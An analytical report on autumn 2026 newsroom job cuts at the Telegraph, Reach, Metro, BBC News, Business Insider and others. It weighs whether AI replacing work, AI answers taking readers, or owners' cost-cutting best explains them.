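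## Job cuts at other news publishers in autumn 2026

The Telegraph announced its cuts three days after BBC News proposed cutting about 100 jobs, and two weeks after the free newspaper Metro proposed cutting about 60. Reach, the largest commercial news publisher in the UK and Ireland, had announced larger cuts in September. Business Insider, which Axel Springer also owns, announced cuts in December.

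The four employers gave different reasons for their job cuts. Managers at Reach and Business Insider said AI was taking away readers. Metro and BBC News did not mention AI in the published parts of their announcements. None of the four said that software would do the work of the people leaving, although two broadcasters had said something similar in the summer.

### Reach

On 16 September 2026 Reach, the Mirror's publisher, told staff it planned to cut about 220 editorial jobs and create 60, a net loss of about 160. Press Gazette's *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs* puts Reach's production and editorial staff at 2,494 at the end of 2025, so the 220 cuts are about 9% of that staff and the net loss is about 6%. The actual percentages are probably a little higher, because some editorial staff had already taken voluntary redundancy during 2026. Williams's *Daily Mirror and Express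 publisher plans 220 job cuts in editorial overhaul* reports that Reach also planned to cut about 65 of its roughly 500 commercial jobs.

David Higgerson, Reach's chief content officer, told staff that Google was sending the publisher fewer readers. He blamed AI Overviews and changes to the algorithm behind Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones. He also blamed the BBC, saying that up to 70% of its local output mirrored what publishers like Reach already produced. In the first half of 2026, Reach's page views fell by 40% and its sales by 9%.

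The published passages don't separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of Discover. Google can change which links Discover shows without any AI answer replacing a visit. Between November 2024 and November 2025, visits to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% from Google search and by 21% from Discover, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat summarized by the University of Oxford.

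Reach is responding by publishing less. Higgerson wanted "less emphasis on story volume" and more original journalism, and said the company would judge articles mainly by how long people actively spend on them instead of by page views. Most of the new jobs are in subscriptions and longer videos. Reach is also closing Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo, local sites in places where it is not the dominant publisher.

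The NUJ called Reach's plan to cut jobs an "act of self-sabotage" and said the company was still profitable, with a forecast operating profit of £96 million for the year, according to The Irish Times' *Reach’s decision to close GalwayBeo and cut jobs an ‘act of self-sabotage’* (2026). Laura Davison, the union's general secretary, said years of cuts had left journalists with unsustainable workloads. She thought the cuts undermined the shift to subscriptions and original reporting, which her members had broadly welcomed.

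The profit figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Part of the profit depends on cuts, since the NUJ (2026) itself said in a July statement that Reach was cutting costs by 10% this year, instead of the planned 5–6%, to reach the £96 million. Reach must also pay £57 million into its pension fund this year. AJ Bell's *Reach halves dividend as swings to loss amid fewer Google referrals* (2026) reports that the company made a loss in the first half and halved its dividend.

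Still, the union's argument about scale has merit. Assuming each job costs £50,000 a year, keeping all 160 would cost about £8 million a year, a twelfth of the forecast profit. Reach could have kept them if it had been willing to miss its target.

### The argument about AI at the Mirror

Reach and the NUJ had clashed over AI a year earlier. In September 2025 the company proposed 321 redundancies and 135 new jobs, a net cut of 186, and told more than 600 journalists that they were at risk of redundancy, according to Tobitt (2025) in *Reach to cut editorial headcount by 186 in ‘biggest reorganisation’ yet*. A new central team, the live news network, would cover general and breaking news for many titles.

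The union's members at the Daily Mirror and Sunday Mirror then voted on whether to strike. Of the 83 members entitled to vote, 44 voted, 42 of them in favour, according to Brooker's *Mirror journalists back strike action over redundancies and AI*. The votes in favour were 95% of those cast but came from only 51% of eligible members. The ballot covered compulsory redundancies, AI and rota changes, so it doesn't show how many people would have gone on strike over AI alone. At Reach's Scottish titles, 72% of those voting supported a strike, but turnout was 48%, too low for a valid result. The union blamed the low turnout on a short timetable and slow post.

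Davison objected to Reach "using artificial intelligence to centralise and duplicate content" and giving the remaining staff more work to fill the gap. She did not claim that software had taken over any particular journalist's job. Davison acknowledged that Reach denied doing what she described, but her members did not accept the denial. In its reply to the ballot, the company promised regular updates on its use of AI and said that everyone would begin to use it more.

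The two sides may partly have been describing the same change. If a central team writes one story for ten titles, the other nine newsrooms no longer need to write it, with or without AI. AI software that adapts the story for each title makes this sharing easier. AI can therefore help an employer cut jobs without doing anyone's entire job, and the employer can truthfully say that AI has not replaced any reporter.

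To settle the argument, the union would need to know how many stories the software drafts or adapts and how many people used to do that work. Reach does not seem to have published either number. Staff representatives at the Telegraph could ask for the same figures in their own consultation, especially for the desks due to merge.

After six weeks of consultation at Reach, the number of redundancies was broadly what the company had proposed, Brooker reports. In a later article, *Senior editorial staff and editors hit hard by Reach cutbacks*, Brooker (2025) expected the net reduction to end up somewhat below 186. This is only one case, but it is not encouraging for Telegraph journalists who hope consultation will save many jobs.

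### Metro and BBC News

Metro belongs to DMGT, which tried to buy the Telegraph. By 9 October, Metro had told 90 employees that their jobs were at risk and expected to make 61 of them redundant, according to Press Gazette's *Metro proposes to cut 60 jobs across print and online*. It was also creating three jobs making online videos and other content, so the net loss would be 58. It is unclear what share of Metro's total staff would lose their jobs, because some employees were never at risk.

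Metro's process was quicker than the Telegraph's. The paper planned to tell people by 9 November whether they still had a job, and those leaving were to work their last day on 30 November.

Management had explained its thinking in September, when Metro's editor-in-chief left during a review of the business. Press Gazette's *Metro editor exits as 'radical change' needed to curb losses* quotes a memo about "seismic changes" affecting all publishers, especially those that rely on advertising. The aim was to put Metro "back on a sustainable footing". The published passages of the memo mention neither AI nor Google.

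Press Gazette made that connection itself. Metro's website and app reached 16.1 million people in the UK in May 2024, just before Google introduced AI Overviews there, and 11.4 million in September 2026, a fall of 29%. But about 60% of that decline came in the last year, when the audience fell by a fifth, so the arrival of AI Overviews doesn't explain the timing by itself. Google may have shown more of them since, or readers may have left for other reasons, such as social video. AI answers could well have contributed to Metro's difficulties, but management's explanation isn't evidence for or against that.

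BBC News is the clearest example of a newsroom shrinking for other reasons. On 20 October its new director, Rachel Jupp, announced the net closure of just over 100 roles, which would save £5.5 million. There is no published gross figure. BBC News has roughly 4,500 employees, according to TheWrap's *BBC News Proposes Cutting More Than 100 Jobs*, so the net cut is a little over 2% of staff. In June the BBC had announced a net reduction of 200 roles in News, which brings the total for the two rounds to almost 7%. Jupp expects to propose further savings early in 2027.

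The BBC as a whole wants to save £500 million by 2028. Its income from the licence fee, which UK households pay to watch live television or use iPlayer, has fallen by about a quarter in real terms since 2017, according to *BBC slashes 100 jobs, closes two channels*, an AFP report in Hong Kong's The Standard. Jupp added that news habits were changing and that too many younger people were not finding the BBC. The published parts of her message don't mention AI. AI answers also can't hurt the BBC as directly as they hurt Reach, because a household pays the same licence fee however many BBC articles it opens.

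Some of the Telegraph's language about its new structure was common that autumn. On 9 September the broadcaster Channel 4 announced that it would cut 340 jobs, or 28% of its workforce, to create "a simpler, more focused organisation". Its chief executive, Priya Dogra, said that running the company now took 40p of every £1 of revenue, compared with 32p in 2019. In February The Sun had proposed merging its features team with a celebrity and lifestyle desk, with the expected loss of about a dozen jobs. The Telegraph similarly plans to merge features with lifestyle. *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) covers both cases and does not quote either employer mentioning AI. A simpler structure and merged desks are therefore poor evidence that software is taking over the work.

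### Business Insider

On 2 December Business Insider announced that it would cut about 25% of its staff, in both the United States and the UK. It gave no number of jobs in the published parts of its memo. Christian Baesler, who joined as chief executive in June, wrote that search engines and social media now sent less reliable traffic and that "AI answers more and more questions directly". He did not say how much of the decline in traffic was due to AI answers.

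Business Insider's visits fell by 73% in five years, according to Similarweb figures that Press Gazette published. Visits grew for a while before August 2024 but have since dropped by 67%, to 39.2 million in October 2026. AI answers are a more plausible cause of this recent fall than of the losses before ChatGPT existed. Search still brings 40% of the site's visits, so it remains exposed to changes Google makes.

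Baesler wants a smaller company built around named journalists and specialist subjects. It has seven "franchises" so far, such as Hedge Fund Insider and CMO Insider (for marketing executives), each led by one or two journalists. From 2027 these journalists will receive a share of the value they create. A "depth" team will write mainly for subscribers, while a "reach" team covers breaking news and publishes personal essays. A more expensive subscription is due early in 2027.

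This resembles Reach's plan and parts of the Telegraph's, since all three companies are relying on distinctive journalism and readers who come to them directly. Business Insider had already increased original reporting and exclusives from 40% of its output in 2024 to 80% by August 2026, while visits collapsed. A loyal subscriber is worth far more than a passing visitor, so the fall in visits doesn't prove the strategy wrong. But the additional original reporting did not earn enough in time to prevent another round of cuts.

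### The part AI plays in the stated reasons

Two broadcasters made the clearest claims that technology would do the work, both in the summer. In July GB News, a British news channel, proposed cutting up to 90 jobs, about a third of its workforce. Tobitt reports that the channel believed it could manage with fewer people because it had automated some of its workflows. It has used AI-generated sports bulletins since 2024. But GB News also lost £22 million in the year to May 2025, so it had a strong reason to save money regardless of automation.

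In August the American broadcaster Scripps announced 268 job cuts, mainly at local television stations. Its chief executive, Adam Symson, said it was "leaning into AI, automation, technology and the centralisation of some roles" and promised an "AI-powered broadcast journalism company". The Telegraph used almost the same phrase, but more is known about what it means at Scripps. The company is introducing news programmes without presenters in about a dozen places, using AI to help link recorded reports. Local presenters are among those who have left.

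The table sorts the cases by the employer's explanation, which may differ from the real cause.

| Employer, 2026 | Jobs cut and created | Share of staff | Part AI plays in the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB News, July | Up to 90 cut, some created | About a third | Automation does some of the work |
| Scripps, August | 268 cut | About 12%, with earlier cuts and unfilled jobs | AI does some of the work |
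| Channel 4, 9 September | 340 cut | 28% | Not mentioned |
| Reach, 16 September | About 220 cut, 60 created | 9% of editorial staff, 6% net | AI takes the readers |
| Metro, 9 October | 61 cut, 3 created | Unknown | Not mentioned |
| BBC News, 20 October | Just over 100 net | About 2% | Not mentioned |
| Telegraph, 23 October | Up to 100 cut, according to insiders | About 8% of the group | AI is the direction of investment |
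| Business Insider, 2 December | Number not published | About 25% | AI takes the readers |

Among the publishers covered here with job cuts in autumn 2026, only the Telegraph's management presented AI mainly as something to invest in. In the published passages, Hulshoff Pol did not blame AI for lost readers, although in its accounts the Telegraph did blame it for losing readers in its travel and lifestyle business.

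Whether a company's output shrinks can help test such explanations. A company can produce about the same amount with fewer people if software takes over their work, and GB News said that its programmes would not change. A publisher that loses readers to AI has more reason to drop what no longer makes money, as Reach is doing. The Telegraph has not said whether it will publish fewer articles on culture or sport, where insiders expected the heaviest job losses.

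Employers also have reasons to prefer one explanation for job cuts to another. Blaming Google puts the cause outside the company, and an AI strategy makes a smaller staff look like progress. A manager who expects a fight with a union may avoid mentioning AI at all. A survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism is useful here because it asked 280 media leaders in 51 countries about AI without asking them to explain a particular job cut. In the institute's report on trends for 2026, 67% said that AI efficiencies had not eliminated any jobs so far. The survey came before the announcements at GB News and Scripps, and the tools have improved since, but it suggests that replacing staff with AI was still uncommon at the start of the year.

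### The industry totals

Press Gazette counted at least 3,444 journalism job cuts in the UK and the United States in 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *More than 3,000 journalism job cuts tracked in UK and US*). That was 11% fewer than in 2024 and 42% fewer than in 2023, excluding about 2,000 Canadian jobs from the 2023 count. About two-thirds of the 2025 cuts were in the United States. The count is based on company announcements and press reports, mostly about larger employers, so the true number is probably much higher. It also includes some jobs outside newsrooms.

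Press Gazette's list of 2026 job cuts had no running total on 21 October, two days before the Telegraph's announcement, but the entries with numbers add up to roughly 2,800, about the same pace as in 2025. That figure includes the BBC rounds listed separately, but not the rest of the BBC's plan to cut up to 2,000 jobs across the corporation. It also excludes up to 315 casual workers whom the Guardian will stop using. Including the whole BBC plan would put 2026 well above 2025, but many of those jobs are not in journalism and some will not go until 2027 or later.

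Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, recorded 5,559 job cuts in the US media sector from January to October 2026, 67% fewer than in the same months of 2025, People Matters reports. "Media" probably covers much more than news here, since the total for those months of 2025 would be nearly 17,000.

Of the three full years, 2023 had the most cuts, although AI tools were much weaker then and Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews in the UK. These totals therefore don't support the idea that AI is causing newsroom redundancies to keep rising. But a count of announced cuts misses people who leave and are not replaced, and an industry that has already shrunk has fewer jobs left to cut. Reach had 3,369 production and editorial employees in 2022 and 2,494 at the end of 2025, so cutting the same number of jobs now would take a larger share of its newsrooms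 than in 2022.

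## How far AI explains the Telegraph cuts

AI can lead to job cuts at a newspaper in three ways. It may do work that staff used to do, AI answers may draw readers away from the paper, or the owner may cut some jobs to pay for AI and new products. The cuts may also have causes unrelated to AI. A new owner may want a better return on its purchase, or the three-year sale may have delayed changes that were already due. These five explanations overlap, but each should leave different evidence.

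| Explanation | What should follow if it is true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI now does the work | Cuts in production and other routine work, named tasks, much the same output from fewer people | Weak |
| AI answers have taken readers | Fewer visits from search, less digital advertising, cuts where the readers were lost | Some real losses, but a poor match with the desks |
| Money is moving to AI and new products | A budget, new jobs, little increase in profit | A stated aim without sums |
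| The new owner is cutting costs | An early financial review, cuts in every department, higher profit | Fairly strong |
| The sale delayed changes | Older plans that management could not carry out | Good for the reorganisation, poor for the smaller staff |

### Whether AI does the work

When Axel Springer cut jobs at Bild in 2023, it expected changes for staff who prepare articles for publication, such as subeditors and proofreaders, according to MediaPost. Software can do much of that work. If AI were replacing staff at the Telegraph, the same groups should lose the most jobs.

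The reports suggest reasons other than AI. Insiders named culture, sport and fashion as areas facing cuts, and the four people The New World expected to leave are columnists and senior editors. Columnists are among the hardest people on a newspaper to replace with software because readers follow them for their opinions and their names.

This evidence is limited because each desk does several types of work. A culture desk employs critics, but also people who edit reviews and write up announcements. A sports desk handles results and routine match reports, which Axel Springer was already automating in 2018. Diary columnists also report when a famous writer leaves, but seldom when a production editor does. So some of the 100 jobs could well be routine, even though the people named did not have routine jobs.

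The planned mergers need no AI either, since newspapers merged desks to save money long before ChatGPT.

If all 100 jobs came from the 861 people who worked in editorial and production in 2025, and the Telegraph wanted to publish as much as before, AI would have to save roughly 11.6% of the newsroom's working time. In a 37.5-hour week, that is about four hours and 20 minutes per person, after subtracting the time spent checking its output. AI could save far more than that in some jobs, especially print layout, but much less in others, such as a theatre critic's, where it might save an hour on transcription.

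Savings on that scale are possible with current models, but a newspaper would normally first have to introduce the tools, change how people work and see whether the results were good enough. Axel Springer had owned the Telegraph for less than four months when it announced the cuts. The previous management had used generative AI since 2024, and its newsroom grew. At the start of 2026, most media leaders in the Reuters Institute's survey said AI had not eliminated any jobs at their companies. These were their own impressions, but managers have little reason to play down savings.

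Management may know more than it has published. It could also be cutting jobs now because it expects AI to do the work in 2027, in which case the remaining staff would have to do it until then.

### Whether AI answers have taken the readers

The Telegraph's UK online audience shrank by 11% in the year to August 2026, and the time people spent there fell by 18%, according to Ipsos iris figures in Press Gazette. At first sight, AI answers could explain both declines.

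The timing fits the AI explanation less well. Press Gazette's *50 biggest news websites in UK* (2026) gives the Telegraph's audience for several other months and the year-on-year change, so the previous year's figures can also be calculated.

| Month | Telegraph's UK online audience |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 15.3m |
| April 2025 | About 17.7m |
| August 2025 | About 17.3m |
| December 2025 | 17.4m |
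| February 2026 | 14.6m |
| April 2026 | 15.4m |
| August 2026 | 15.4m |

Google introduced AI Overviews in the UK in August 2024. The Telegraph's audience grew strongly after that, held up through 2025 and then dropped within about two months. By August 2026 it was back to its December 2024 level. Much of the drop came in February, a short month in which 44 of the 50 largest news sites lost audience. If AI answers were spreading steadily, the decline should have been more gradual. A change in how Google ranks or recommends articles, or a quieter period for news, would better explain the sudden drop, although Google may also have expanded its AI answers at about that time.

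Other publishers' audiences also shrank, whatever the cause. The Independent's audience was 14% smaller in August 2026 than a year before, and the time people spent with it fell by 17%, according to Press Gazette's *Independent doubles revenue in six years to reach £55m*. The Telegraph's decline is therefore ordinary for a British news site in 2026, and is weak evidence of how well the paper was run.

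The fall in time spent is harder to attribute to AI answers. People who arrive from Google to check one fact stay briefly, so losing them should barely change the total time spent and should raise the average per remaining reader. The Daily Mail fits this pattern. In December 2025 its audience was 14% smaller than a year earlier, but total time spent rose by 1% (Tobitt, 2026, *DMGT reports revenue dip as Google changes hit traffic for Mail publisher*).

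The average visitor spent about 39 minutes on the Telegraph's site and apps in August 2026, down from 42 a year earlier. The number of visitors fell by about 1.9 million, and the total time spent fell by 131 million minutes. The lost visitors would account for that whole drop only if they had averaged 69 minutes a month, far more than the average reader. So either some of the Telegraph's most devoted readers left, or those who stayed read less. People may have turned to chatbots for news they used to read in the Telegraph, but video, social media and a less eventful August are also possible causes. The measurements also rely partly on a panel of 10,000 people, so small differences may be noise.

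### How much a subscription paper depends on search

The Telegraph does not appear to publish how much of its traffic comes from search, and the share varies widely among other publishers. The magazine publisher Bauer gets more than 60% of its web traffic from unpaid search results, according to Press Gazette. At the Daily Mail, more than 60% of traffic comes directly to the site, Digiday reports. The chief executive of the Financial Times says most of its traffic and income comes from readers who seek out the paper, according to Press Gazette's *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025*. The Telegraph has many subscribers and newsletter readers, so it is probably closer to the Mail and the FT than to Bauer.

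Enders Analysis, a media research firm, studied the Google rankings of six British newspapers in July 2025, using an index from the search-data company Sistrix that tracks how prominently a site appears in the results for 100,000 search terms. The Telegraph had kept 95% of its January 2022 visibility, the most of the six, while the Mirror had kept only 20%, according to *Major UK publishers have seen Google search visibility ‘drop’* (Tobitt, 2025). The index doesn't measure visits, which can fall even if a newspaper ranks as high as before, because an AI answer above the links may satisfy the reader.

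Enders also measured the share of each paper's search terms that produced an AI Overview. The Telegraph's share was 16% in June 2025, the lowest of the six papers, though that was up from 4% in March. Enders expected the effect on publishers' revenue to be modest because it depends on three percentages multiplied together: the share of visits that come from search, the share of searches with an AI Overview, and the share of clicks that each overview takes away.

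The method can be applied to the Telegraph, assuming that 30% of its visits come from search. A study by the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, found that people who see an AI Overview are half as likely to click on a link, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). Google disputes Pew's method. On these figures, the Telegraph would lose 30% × 16% × 50%, or 2.4%, of its visits. If it got 60% of its visits from search, as Bauer does, it would lose 4.8%. For it to lose 11% with a search share of 30%, AI Overviews would have to appear on 73% of its search terms, rather than 16%.

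That would be a huge increase since June 2025, though the share had quadrupled in the three months before. The calculation also leaves out chatbots and treats every search term as equally important. It suggests AI Overviews could explain part of the lost audience, but probably not all.

The Telegraph has less money at stake than the audience figures suggest, because digital advertising makes up only about 8% of the group's revenue. If that advertising revenue fell in line with the audience, the Telegraph would lose about £2.4 million a year. Tobitt reports that it grew by 8% in 2025, while digital advertising revenue at the Daily Mail's owner, DMGT, fell by 15%. DMGT blamed AI Overviews for its loss of traffic, but a Daily Mail representative quoted by Digiday said they had "exacerbated an existing problem" and were not the root cause of all the paper's difficulties with search.

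The damage at the Telegraph was clearest in travel and lifestyle, where the company's explanation that AI Overviews took the traffic is believable. Enders found that many of the Telegraph searches that triggered an AI Overview were requests for recommendations, such as "best place to stay in…". An AI answer can fully meet such a request, and the newspaper then loses any commission it would have earned on a hotel booked through its site.

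AI answers could also hurt subscriptions, because people who never visit a newspaper's site are unlikely to subscribe. Enders considered this a greater threat than lost advertising. The Telegraph ended 2025 about 55,000 digital subscriptions short of management's forecast, a gap worth roughly £5 million a year at the average revenue of £92 each. But management made that forecast in November, and it would have been very hard to miss by so much in the remaining weeks, so the forecast and the result may count different things.

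If AI answers caused the redundancies, management should be cutting the subjects that lost readers to those answers. The best evidence by subject comes from a study for the AOP, which represents online publishers. It covered 10.8 billion page views at eight British publishing groups in the first half of 2025. Reeves (2026) reports in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* that visits from Google search fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters, and by about 5% at news publishers. The table compares the results by subject and type of article with what is known of the Telegraph's plans.

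| Subject or type of article | Change in visits from Google, early 2025 | Telegraph's reported plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | Up 37% | Among the heaviest cuts |
| Opinion | Up 4% | Merger of comment with analysis |
| Politics | Down 7% | Less affected |
| Finance and business | Down 23% | Growth abroad |

The plans are almost the opposite of what the losses would suggest. Management seems to be choosing subjects for their appeal to foreign subscribers, without much regard to which ones Google's answers have damaged. The study compares only one winter with one spring, so the football calendar may have raised the figure for sport, and travel rose 22% in the same quarter even though the Telegraph's travel business did badly that year. The forecast in the title of Reeves's article, that search traffic will halve by late 2027, comes from repeating that single quarterly decline nine times.

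### What the cuts are worth to Axel Springer

A buyer that wanted to save money would probably examine the finances early, cut across the whole company and act before staff settled into new routines. Axel Springer roughly followed this pattern. The New World described a consultants' review that took place before the cuts, and a source described to Lauer and Tabahriti a 15% reduction across every department. That percentage seems more like a savings target than a count of tasks software can do.

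The price Axel Springer paid for the Telegraph gives it a reason to want more profit. It paid £575 million, about 12 times the Telegraph's annual adjusted operating profit of about £48 million. ExtraDienst doesn't give a year for that profit, but it is almost certainly 2025, because the revenue and loss reported with it match the 2025 accounts.

Suppose that each of 100 jobs costs £75,000 a year, including pension contributions and the employer's national insurance. This is an assumption, and the true average may be lower. The sums then look like this:

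- The annual saving is 100 × £75,000 = £7.5 million, or about 16% of the adjusted profit.
- Adjusted profit rises from £48 million to £55.5 million, and the purchase price falls to 10.4 times profit.
- At 12 times profit, an extra £7.5 million a year adds about £90 million to the value of the business. Axel Springer outbid DMGT by £75 million.
- If redundancy pay averaged £50,000 a person, also an assumption, the cost would be £5 million, and the savings would cover it in eight months.

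If the 15% applied to all 1,286 employees, the saving would be about £14.5 million, or 30% of the adjusted profit.

Adjusted profit also makes the Telegraph look financially stronger than it is. Even without the one-off costs of 2025, the group would have made only about £9 million before tax, nearly £40 million less than its adjusted profit. Some of that gap is probably depreciation and amortisation, which spread the cost of earlier investments over several years. The £7.5 million saving is 16% of adjusted profit but roughly 80% of the £9 million, so a finance director who looks mainly at profit before tax would find the cuts much more attractive than the 16% suggests.

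Recent changes in profit and staffing could also explain the size of the cuts without AI. Adjusted profit fell by about £6.6 million between 2024 and 2025, although the two figures may cover slightly different parts of the group. Over the same period, the average number of employees rose by 57. At £75,000 each, they would have cost £4.3 million a year, about two-thirds of the lost profit. At the same cost per employee, cutting 100 jobs would return profit to roughly its 2024 level.

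However, the Telegraph's profit margin was about twice those of the FT Group and DMGT's consumer media division, which were each about 9%, though companies calculate these figures differently. Axel Springer also had enough cash to wait, but it chose to cut early. Management's phrase "necessary for the future of the business" describes its ambitions better than any immediate danger.

The savings would also do little to meet Döpfner's goal of doubling Axel Springer's value. To double its own value at an unchanged multiple of profit, the Telegraph would have to raise its adjusted profit by £48 million. Cutting 100 jobs would provide about a sixth of that, and the rest would have to come from growth. This is consistent with Döpfner's reported remark that the company could not reach its goal through cuts.

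### Whether the money is going into AI and new products

This explanation is the closest to what Hulshoff Pol told staff. It competes with the previous one because Axel Springer cannot spend the same £7.5 million on new work and also keep it as profit. If it were reinvesting all the money, there should be a budget and a list of vacancies, and total headcount might hardly change. Reach announced new jobs alongside its cuts, but TMG has not published a figure for any new jobs.

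The reported cuts in culture and sport do support the explanation. A British reader may subscribe partly for the cricket or the theatre reviews, but an American is less likely to.

The Financial Times shows why the plan might appeal to an owner. Its individual subscribers bring in an average of £412 a year, more than four times the Telegraph's digital average. Its events division earned £60 million in revenue in 2025, 61% more than the year before, and its corporate subscriptions also grew. The Telegraph's plan includes events, B2B and business journalism. But the FT bought another events company to achieve its events growth, and it has spent many years selling to companies and banks, so the Telegraph is starting far behind it.

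If management reinvests the savings, it is unlikely to spend most of them on AI. About six people worked on generative AI at the Telegraph in 2024. At £75,000 each they would cost £450,000 a year, so the company could increase that team fivefold and still have more than £5 million of the savings left. Software licences and computing would add to the cost of AI, but American reporters, video and events would probably cost more.

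Some AI products need journalists. The Independent's Bulletin, which gives short versions of the news, combines Google's Gemini model with a dedicated team of journalists. A similar service at the Telegraph could create a few jobs while the paper cut others.

### Whether the sale delayed changes that were due

Hulshoff Pol blamed the sale for the Telegraph's slow progress, and she had good evidence for part of this. Tobitt reports that the government's orders restricting management changes were still in force in November 2025. Merging large desks changes who is in charge of what, so careful managers might well have put it off.

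The previous management also had such changes in mind. In its 2024 accounts, it described a move from a print strategy dependent on advertising to a digital one dependent on subscriptions, and said this required "continued evolution and alignment of people, processes and systems". DMGT had no such restrictions and merged its print and online teams in January 2025, announcing up to 99 job cuts. The Telegraph's mergers look rather like a delayed version of that reorganisation.

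But the orders did not stop TMG from hiring or dismissing ordinary staff, and it did both in 2025. If managers believed TMG had too many journalists, they could at least have stopped recruiting. The delay can explain why the reorganisation came all at once, but not why the newsroom needed to shrink.

Lloyds took The Spectator and the Telegraph from the same family and put them up for sale at the same time, but The Spectator's new owner responded to past neglect by spending more. The investor Paul Marshall bought the magazine in September 2024 and promised to "make good previous underinvestment". In 2025 its revenue grew by 8% to £19.5 million, and it lost £3.2 million before tax, which the publisher attributed to spending on technology and talent, according to Press Gazette's *Spectator returns to revenue growth after sale to Paul Marshall*.

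Marshall could afford this more easily because the magazine is small. A proportionate loss at the Telegraph would be about £45 million a year, which few owners would accept. Still, the comparison shows that a long sale does not automatically lead to redundancies. The new owner decides how to catch up, and Axel Springer chose to start by cutting costs.

### How accurate the headline is

The claim that AI is replacing 100 Telegraph staff goes further than most of the original reporting. Katz's headline, for example, announces 100 job cuts "in AI Overhaul", a fair summary of how the company described its plans. Vesti.bg calls the cuts a move towards a "global business powered by AI". Someone who reads only such headlines could easily conclude that software is taking over the jobs.

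There is a decent case for attributing the cuts to AI. Axel Springer said in 2023 that AI would replace some of Bild's staff, and Döpfner later told Business Insider's journalists that it did replace some jobs. The company already uses AI for print layout and routine news, the tools have improved greatly since 2023, and the Telegraph's management announced its AI plans and the redundancies in the same email. Management would also have good reasons not to name publicly the tasks AI would take over while it was consulting staff. If the cuts affect administration and production as well as writers, AI may take over more of the work than reports from the newsroom suggest.

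The case against AI as the explanation is stronger because it relies less on what management might be hiding. The affected staff whose names are known are mostly writers and senior editors. Consultants reviewed the finances before the cuts, and the savings would roughly restore the profit lost in 2025. The mergers save money without any software. Employers elsewhere also said that technology would do the work when they believed it. GB News and Scripps did so in the summer, although GB News could have blamed its heavy losses. Hulshoff Pol made no such statement in the published parts of her memo.

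On this evidence, cost-cutting by a new owner explains most of the reduction, and the plan for new products and foreign readers explains much of which desks face cuts. AI-generated answers probably added to the financial pressure, mainly in travel and lifestyle coverage. AI doing the work of departing staff probably accounts for a small share of the cuts, and possibly none so far. The headline "Telegraph's new owner plans up to 100 job cuts while it invests in AI" would be close to accurate, though the owner has so far only promised the investment.
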